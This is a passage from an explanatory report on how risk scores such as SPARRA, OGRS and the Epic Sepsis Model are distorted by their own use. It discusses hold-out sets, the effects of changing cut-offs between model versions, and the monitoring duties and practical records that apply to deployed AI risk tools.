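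The Vallejos Group, which includes some of the developers, says on its undated project page that version 4 will soon replace version 3. The group does not mention the higher-score rule there.

Liley, Bohner and colleagues want a SPARRA score to mean the risk a patient would have if GPs had no such score. NHS Scotland, in *What is SPARRA?*, explains a score of 50% simply as a "1 in 2 chance" of admission in the coming year. If GPs use the scores to prevent admissions, fewer than half of the patients whose score of 50% is correct in the first sense should be admitted.

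Refitting less often also limits the problem, if the score is still performing well. When the developers trained a trial model on data up to May 2014 and applied it unchanged at five dates from 2015 to 2017, it ranked patients no worse over time. But those three years came before the pandemic, so we can't tell from them how a formula would perform over a decade that includes it.

### When supervision raises the count

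In criminal justice, a high score often brings surveillance as well as help. Suppose 40 of every 100 people on probation commit an offence within two years. Under ordinary supervision the authorities detect half of those who offend, so the recorded rate is 20%. Under intensive supervision, with more home visits and tests, they detect three-quarters, so the recorded rate is 30%. Anyone who scores 25% or more gets intensive supervision.

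Suppose two groups behave identically but start with different scores, 20% and 30%, perhaps because of an error in the original data. The first group gets ordinary supervision and has a recorded rate of 20%, while the second gets intensive supervision and has a recorded rate of 30%. Every refit reproduces both scores and a calibration check detects no problem, so the original error can persist however often the agency refits. The swings that Liley, Emerson and colleagues describe do not occur, because here a higher score produces a higher recorded rate.

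How much acting on a score distorts the data needed to update it depends on the outcome the score predicts. The original Salient Factor Score counted returns to prison for breaking parole conditions, and PATTERN's general scale counts returns to federal prison. Parole officers can detect more broken conditions by checking more often. OGRS counts only proven reoffending, so a missed appointment cannot raise its outcome rate, though closer police attention can. Child removal has a similar weakness because it usually follows an investigation.

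Supervision may also reduce offending, which makes the records harder to interpret. In the example, if intensive supervision cut actual offending from 40% to 27%, the recorded rate would be about 20%, the same as under ordinary supervision. An analyst could easily conclude that intensive supervision had no effect.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome a score predicts. A court cannot learn whether a detained person would have missed a hearing, and a hospital cannot learn whether a patient it turned away would have survived the operation.

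Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge detains the 40 who seem most worrying, 20 of whom would have missed court, and releases the other 60, 12 of whom miss court. The recorded rate is 20%, but it would have been 32% if the judge had released all 100. If judges later trust a score refitted to these records and release everyone who has it, they will see far more missed hearings than they expected.

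More data of the same kind does not help, because it omits the same people. More outcomes can go missing as a score becomes more influential. If a court detained everyone above a certain score, developers refitting the formula would have no outcomes for those people and would have to estimate their risk from the results of lower-scoring people. The Allegheny developers faced a version of this problem when they fitted their second formula only to cases that staff had investigated.

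If courts assign cases to judges at random, an analyst can learn from the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges release but stricter judges would detain. The analyst still learns nothing about how defendants whom every judge would detain would behave if released.

### Holding some people out

A hold-out set is a group of people, usually chosen at random, for whom staff receive no score. People in this group get the care or supervision they would have got without a score, and statisticians refit the formula using only their outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that people who had a score but went untreated are no substitute. Doctors probably had reasons not to treat them. An agency can still calculate scores for the hold-out set to test the old formula, provided it hides the scores from the people making decisions.

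The hold-out set has to be large enough to fit an accurate formula but small enough that few people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. Doctors would give aspirin, which lowers the risk, to the 10% of women with the highest scores. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, the best hold-out set was 12,684 of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 3%. The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia was 2.354% inside the set and 2.034% outside it, or about 41 extra cases among the women held out.

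That estimate of the extra cases is probably too high. The researchers took the risk without the score from a study in which 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, but they calculated the risk with the score by assuming an untreated rate of about 2.5%. If both calculations use 2.5%, the gap shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.12 percentage points, or 15 extra cases. If holding women out does less harm, a somewhat larger hold-out set would also be justified.

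Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out set confines the harm to a few people, while a biased score affects everyone. They measure harm by counting the extra bad outcomes compared with using a perfectly accurate score. They prove that, with a well-chosen hold-out set, this count need grow no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. With eight times as many people, there would be about four times as many extra bad outcomes, compared with eight times as many if the score had a lasting bias. In their simulation, refitting on everyone led to far more extra bad outcomes than using a hold-out set.

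The argument is much weaker for small agencies. A state that releases 300 men with sexual offences a year would have to withhold scores from most of them for many years to see enough reoffending to refit a formula.

A hold-out set also restores only the records that usual practice would have produced. Judges without a score still detain some people, and child welfare screeners still decline to investigate some reports, so the data still don't show what would have happened if those people had been released or those reports investigated.

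### Is it right to withhold a score?

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the people held out. Simple random selection gives the most representative data, but asking for consent would undermine it, because those who agree would differ from those who refuse. Relying on volunteers respects patients' choices but is likely to produce a biased formula. Selecting whole hospitals or areas at random gives patients in the same place the same care, though people elsewhere may get better care.

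Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set easier to defend for SPARRA than for the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool that updates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A GP has time to notice a SPARRA patient's problems in other ways, and the score is a small part of the decision. A patient whose sepsis alert is missed could die within hours, and Chislett and colleagues call withholding those alerts a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent. But an inaccurate formula is also most dangerous when decisions depend heavily on the score, so holding out patients is hardest to justify where a reliable update is most needed.

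Randomised trials usually rest on equipoise, which means that experts do not know which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets rarely meet this condition, because withholding a score that has been shown to help does harm, and there is no reason to use a score that makes no difference. Their objection is weaker for the many scores that agencies use without anyone having tested their benefit. Withholding one of those from a random group would be a fair experiment and would also provide data unaffected by the score's use.

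### Other ways to recover the missing risk

If an agency records who received help, it can try to model the effect of that help. For example, if trials show that a drug halves the risk of an outcome, and 15% of the patients who took it had that outcome, their risk without the drug would have been about 30%. This calculation fails if the drug works differently outside the trial, or if nobody recorded who took it. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system records treatments and the reasons for them fully enough. SPARRA has no standard intervention to record, since a GP might respond to a score with a phone call, a change of medicine or nothing.

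Liley, Emerson and colleagues also suggest keeping the score fixed and specifying exactly what staff must do at each score level. Analysts would then know what treatment each person received and could update their estimate of its effects. But a score that dictates treatment may need approval as a medical device, and it leaves less room for professional judgement.

An agency could instead use a lottery near the cut-off. If treatment starts at 20%, it could randomly decide who gets it among people who score between 18% and 22%. Withholding treatment is easiest to justify here, because these people are borderline under the rule. With about 200 people in each arm, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if treatment halved a 20% risk. If treatment cut the risk only to 18%, each arm would need about 6,000 people for the same chance. The lottery provides no direct evidence about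 people who score 60%, whose untreated risk may be the hardest to estimate.

Outcomes recorded outside the agency help correct for uneven surveillance more than for the effects of treatment. A hospital will record a child's injury whether or not a caseworker has investigated the family, so hospital data can fill some of the gaps in child welfare records. But if the caseworker's help prevents the injury, the hospital will have no injury to record, and a formula refitted to its data will still underestimate the risk such children face without help.

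### How large is the effect in practice?

For most scores nobody knows, because measuring the effect requires knowing what would have happened without the score. The size depends on how often the score changes someone's care and how much that change helps. If the risk without the score is r, the score changes care for a share s of people, and the change lowers their risk by a fraction d, the recorded risk is

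r × (1 − s × d)

If people's risk would be 30% without the score, and acting on it changes care for everyone and halves their risk, the recorded rate is 15%. If acting on it changes care for only a fifth of people and lowers their risk by a quarter, the recorded rate is 28.5%. An analyst could easily mistake that 1.5-point drop for ordinary drift, and a randomised trial would need over 14,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

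SPARRA's distortion is probably nearer the small end of the range. Liley, Bohner and colleagues assume in one calculation that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If GPs prevented all of these among patients with a 50% risk, the recorded rate would still be 40%, and GPs are unlikely to prevent nearly that many.

OGRS3 shows no sign of a large effect either. If intensive supervision of high scorers greatly reduced their reoffending, the score should have overstated risk most in its top bands. In the 2024 revalidation, it overstated risk by 1.9 percentage points in the highest band and 6.3 points in the "high" band two levels below. But supervision might have prevented some offences and exposed others. Probation staff were also already using earlier versions of OGRS when the 2002 data behind OGRS3 were collected, so the comparison has no baseline from before OGRS was in use.

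There is often little evidence that scores change outcomes. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (2013) gives the example of the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments use to decide how urgently to see patients. Hospitals throughout Europe had adopted it, but researchers had not yet studied its impact on patients. In Allegheny County, the screening tool clearly changed which reports staff investigated, but its effect on children's safety is much less certain.

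Introducing a score in stages can both measure its effect and provide data on outcomes it has not influenced. Chislett and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial in Wales, which introduced an emergency admission score to general practices in random order. The practices still waiting for the score served as a temporary hold-out set. Once every practice is using the score, however, there are no new unaffected outcomes, so a refit ten years later would need a new hold-out set.

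## What do these histories imply for monitoring deployed AI systems?

An agency that uses AI to rate risk has to check its ratings against outcomes, as users of older scores should have done, and check them again whenever the model changes. In 2024, the probation score OGRS3 still used a formula fitted to data on people from 2002, although conditions had changed since then. An AI supplier, by contrast, may replace a model within months. If the agency keeps its old cut-off, staff may unknowingly start acting at a different level of risk. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system used in hundreds of American hospitals, provides evidence on both problems.

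### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version in 2018. It used logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff got an alert when the score passed a cut-off.

Outside tests found that Epic's sepsis model ranked patients less well than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, in one earlier study, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the standard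 cut-offs, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of this was probably a poor fit from the start rather than drift. The formula counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the order can do well in a developer's test but give the doctor no new information.

A sudden change came in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many patients reached a score of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

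| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can't explain the whole increase. Even if all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only other patients had left, the share would have risen only to 14%, and the number of alerts would not have risen. More patients must have reached the cut-off. They may have been dangerously ill, or COVID-19 may have raised the scores of people without sepsis. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell which from the counts.

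The University of Michigan paused its alerts that April after nurses complained that there were too many. This required someone with the authority to switch the alerts off, but that person could act without knowing the cause.

### What version 2 changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system fits it to its own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

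To compare the sites, the researchers found the version 2 score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |

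With these cut-offs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Fitting the model locally can make it more accurate for each hospital's patients, but the same score then means different things in different places.

The last column of the table shows a limit on the 60% figure. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who already had sepsis by then. If those cases count as missed, the model gave a warning for about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

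The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC of version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
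| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

If a hospital had a perfectly calibrated score for Sepsis-3 and then started recording sepsis by the SEP-1 criteria, the ratio of observed to expected cases would fall from 1 to about 0.4, even though its patients were no healthier. This ratio can't be calculated directly from Version 2's scores because they are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

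Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since version 2 of the alert arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals were already using version 1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much alerts in general affect the count.

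Many hospitals did not switch. In August 2025, nearly three years after the release of version 2, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using version 1. An outdated version of an AI product can therefore stay in use at some customers after others have replaced it.

### When the model changes but the cut-off stays

A better model can lead to worse decisions if nobody adjusts the cut-off. Suppose an agency uses an AI classifier to rate 1,000 case files from 0 to 100, and staff review every case rated 70 or more. Of these cases, 100 will have the outcome the agency wants to prevent. The supplier then replaces the classifier with one that ranks cases better but tends to give lower ratings. If the cut-off stays at 70, fewer cases could reach it, and staff could miss more of the 100.

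| | Old model, cut-off 70 | New model, cut-off 70 | New model, cut-off 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewed cases with the outcome | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Outcome rate among reviewed cases | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Cases with the outcome that staff miss | 60 | 70 | 50 |

At the old cut-off, staff miss ten more serious cases than before. A manager might not notice, because a larger share of the cases staff review now turn out to be serious. Moving the cut-off to 55 returns the workload to its earlier level and reduces missed cases to 50.

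The sepsis model's cut-offs would have had to rise substantially between versions 1 and 2. The COVID-19 study used a cut-off of 6 for version 1, while version 2 caught 60% of cases at cut-offs of 14 to 37. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 on version 2 would have flagged about 42,000 visits, more than a fifth of the total, and keeping the cut-off at 6 would have flagged at least as many.

Large language models add another difficulty because their risk ratings may never have been compared with outcomes. A logistic regression gives someone a 20% risk based on how often similar people in the development sample had the outcome. If a caseworker asks a language model to rate a file from 1 to 10, a rating of 7 has no known outcome rate until the agency works one out from past cases. That rate applies only to the same model, the same instructions and similar files. Rewording the instructions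 could shift the ratings as much as changing the model would.

The same file can also get different ratings on different runs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that an AI agent may produce different results when given an identical task twice. If the cut-off for review is 7, and a file gets a 7 in six runs out of ten and a 6 in the other four, whether anyone reviews the case depends partly on luck. To compare two versions fairly, the agency has to run each several times on the same files.

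When the formula behind an older score stayed the same, its rankings usually held up longer than its predicted rates. A new model can rank people differently even if its AUC equals the old one's, because the AUC does not measure which people each model ranks highest. The agency therefore needs to check who would move above or below the cut-off, as researchers did when new heart equations replaced old ones.

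A new model is in one way easier to check than changes in the world, because the agency can run it on old files before the switch and compare its ratings with the old model's the same day. If the agency also knows how those cases turned out, it can calculate new outcome rates and choose a new cut-off without waiting for new outcomes. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 silently for more than five months before considering whether to show its scores to staff.

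However, old cases are a poor test if the new model learned their outcomes during training. A language model may have read news reports or court judgments about the people in the files. A similar problem affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for comparing AI models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A higher score might therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming. An agency can reduce this risk by testing on cases that ended after the model's training data were collected.

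Frequent replacement is hardest to manage when outcomes take a long time to observe. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every six months and the agency predicts reoffending within two years. By the time the first people rated by version 1 complete their follow-up, the agency will be using version 5. It would never see a version's results while that version was still in use. The agency could store the original files and run version 5 on them, or insist on keeping one version for longer. Keeping a version longer would give up some accuracy, but the agency would learn what its ratings mean.

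### What the rules require after launch

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. The maker can then update the device within those limits without a new application. This makes recalibration easier but does not require it. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency published guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

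From January 2025, a separate federal rule required certified health record software to let hospitals see how developers had built and tested a predictive tool, and how they would monitor it over time. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement.

The post-market monitoring chapter of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include many medical devices and some tools for judging the risk of reoffending. Providers do not have to collect police or prosecution data whose disclosure could endanger criminal proceedings, which may leave gaps in the monitoring of justice tools.

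The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the chapter on monitoring. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the monitoring duty for some products as applying since 2 August 2026. The duty probably has little effect yet, because it exists to check that systems meet the postponed requirements.

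Practical guidance is also late. The European Commission was supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but it now has until September 2027 to publish a voluntary one. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that the Parliament updates.

An exemption for older systems could encourage the neglect that was common with older scores. The Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company with an outdated formula therefore has a reason to leave it alone. Changing the intercept might not count as a significant change, but rebuilding the formula probably would. The incentive is weaker for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even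 if their design stays the same.

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 for a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, reliable service, human use, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. It sets no requirements. Workshop participants said that trusted standards were missing and that suppliers released new features faster than users could check them. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

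Many US hospitals appear not to do even basic testing of the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital could answer yes after a single test.

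### A monitoring record

The histories of the older scores suggest that an agency should record eight things and keep them up to date. The table gives example entries for an invented AI tool that rates patients' risk of returning to hospital.

| Entry | Example | Earlier failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Unplanned admission to any hospital in the region within 30 days of discharge | Staff counted new online crimes as contact offences in OSP/C |
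| Reference population and dates | 12,000 adults discharged in 2025 | COMPAS still used norms from 2004–05 in 2012 |
| Model version | Exact model, instructions and cut-off, with the date of each change | A Salient Factor Score of 6 rested on different facts in 1973 and 1998 |
| Input changes | New blood test from 3 March; missing weights up from 2% to 9% | Allegheny's benefits and diagnosis records stopped matching the data behind its formula |
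| Policy changes | Nurses phone every high-risk patient from 1 June | Allegheny began investigating most top-scoring reports, which affected how many children it removed |
| Observed rates by band | High band: 31% predicted, 24% observed | OGRS3's small overall error hid a larger one among people without a full assessment |
| Owner and budget | A named manager who can pause the tool, and a half-time analyst | The Ministry of Justice built OGRS4 but lacked the resources to introduce it |
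| Condition for retirement | Stop using the tool if the error stays outside set limits and nobody repairs it within six months | Reviews of PATTERN kept reporting errors, but no level of error required a refit |

Monitoring reports need to list observed rates separately for each model version. Suppose 40% of the patients that version 1 rated high risk returned to hospital, compared with 20% for version 2. If each version rated the same number of patients high risk, the combined rate would be 30%, which is accurate for neither version.

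The dates of changes in practice matter as much as the outcome rates. Suppose readmissions among high-risk patients fall in June, and the record shows that nurses began phoning those patients that month. An analyst would then know that the calls might have reduced readmissions, and that the fall might not be a reason to refit the model.

For the retirement condition, the hospital might set limits of 0.8 and 1.25 on the observed-to-expected ratio and act if the ratio falls outside them in two quarterly checks in a row. Each check would need about 100 expected readmissions, or 1,000 discharges at an average risk of 10%, because with fewer the ratio could often cross the limits by chance. Setting the limits before launch makes it harder for a manager who likes the tool to explain away bad results.

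Usually, neither the supplier nor the agency can complete the record alone, because the supplier knows when the model changed and the agency knows what happened to the people who were scored. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. An agency could use the purchase contract to require notice of every new version, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and the right to test them on its own cases.

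### Cost, privacy and too many alarms

Monitoring costs money that smaller organisations may not have. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test their models locally. A small clinic may also need years to record enough outcomes for a reliable check.

Sharing the work helps with both problems. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the team compared the results without sharing any patient data. But when each hospital fits its own copy of a model, one hospital's results are a weaker guide to another's. Small organizations that use such models might do better with a single shared version that someone else can test on enough people. A full record would be excessive for a tool that only affects, for example, the order in which a clerk opens routine letters.

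Good monitoring can conflict with privacy. An agency can calculate how often the predicted outcome occurred in each risk band from a record of each person's band, model version and outcome. But to test a new model on old cases, it has to keep the full files for years, and these may include medical notes or allegations of abuse. Keeping a random sample of 2,000 files would expose fewer people, but the sample would contain few people from small groups. Checking for racial bias also requires data on race, which European law restricts. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let agencies that use AI process such data for this purpose, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

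Sometimes the outcome is missing because a judge detained the person or staff never tested the patient. A monitoring record cannot supply these outcomes, but it can list how many people in each risk band have no known outcome. If that number rises after a new model is introduced, the observed rates are less reliable than before, even if they look stable. Where it is safe to withhold the ratings, a hold-out set could recover some of the missing information.

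Too many alerts can wear staff down until they ignore the important ones. With version 2 of the sepsis model, staff at the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the rest more accurate. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both studies of the alerts, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

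Alarms about drift can cause fatigue among the people who monitor models. If a hospital checks 50 models every week with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it will get about 130 false alarms a year even if every model is working properly. Checking each model quarterly would cut that to about ten, but a serious fault could go unnoticed for three months. The hospital could check the few models that trigger urgent treatment every week and the rest every quarter.
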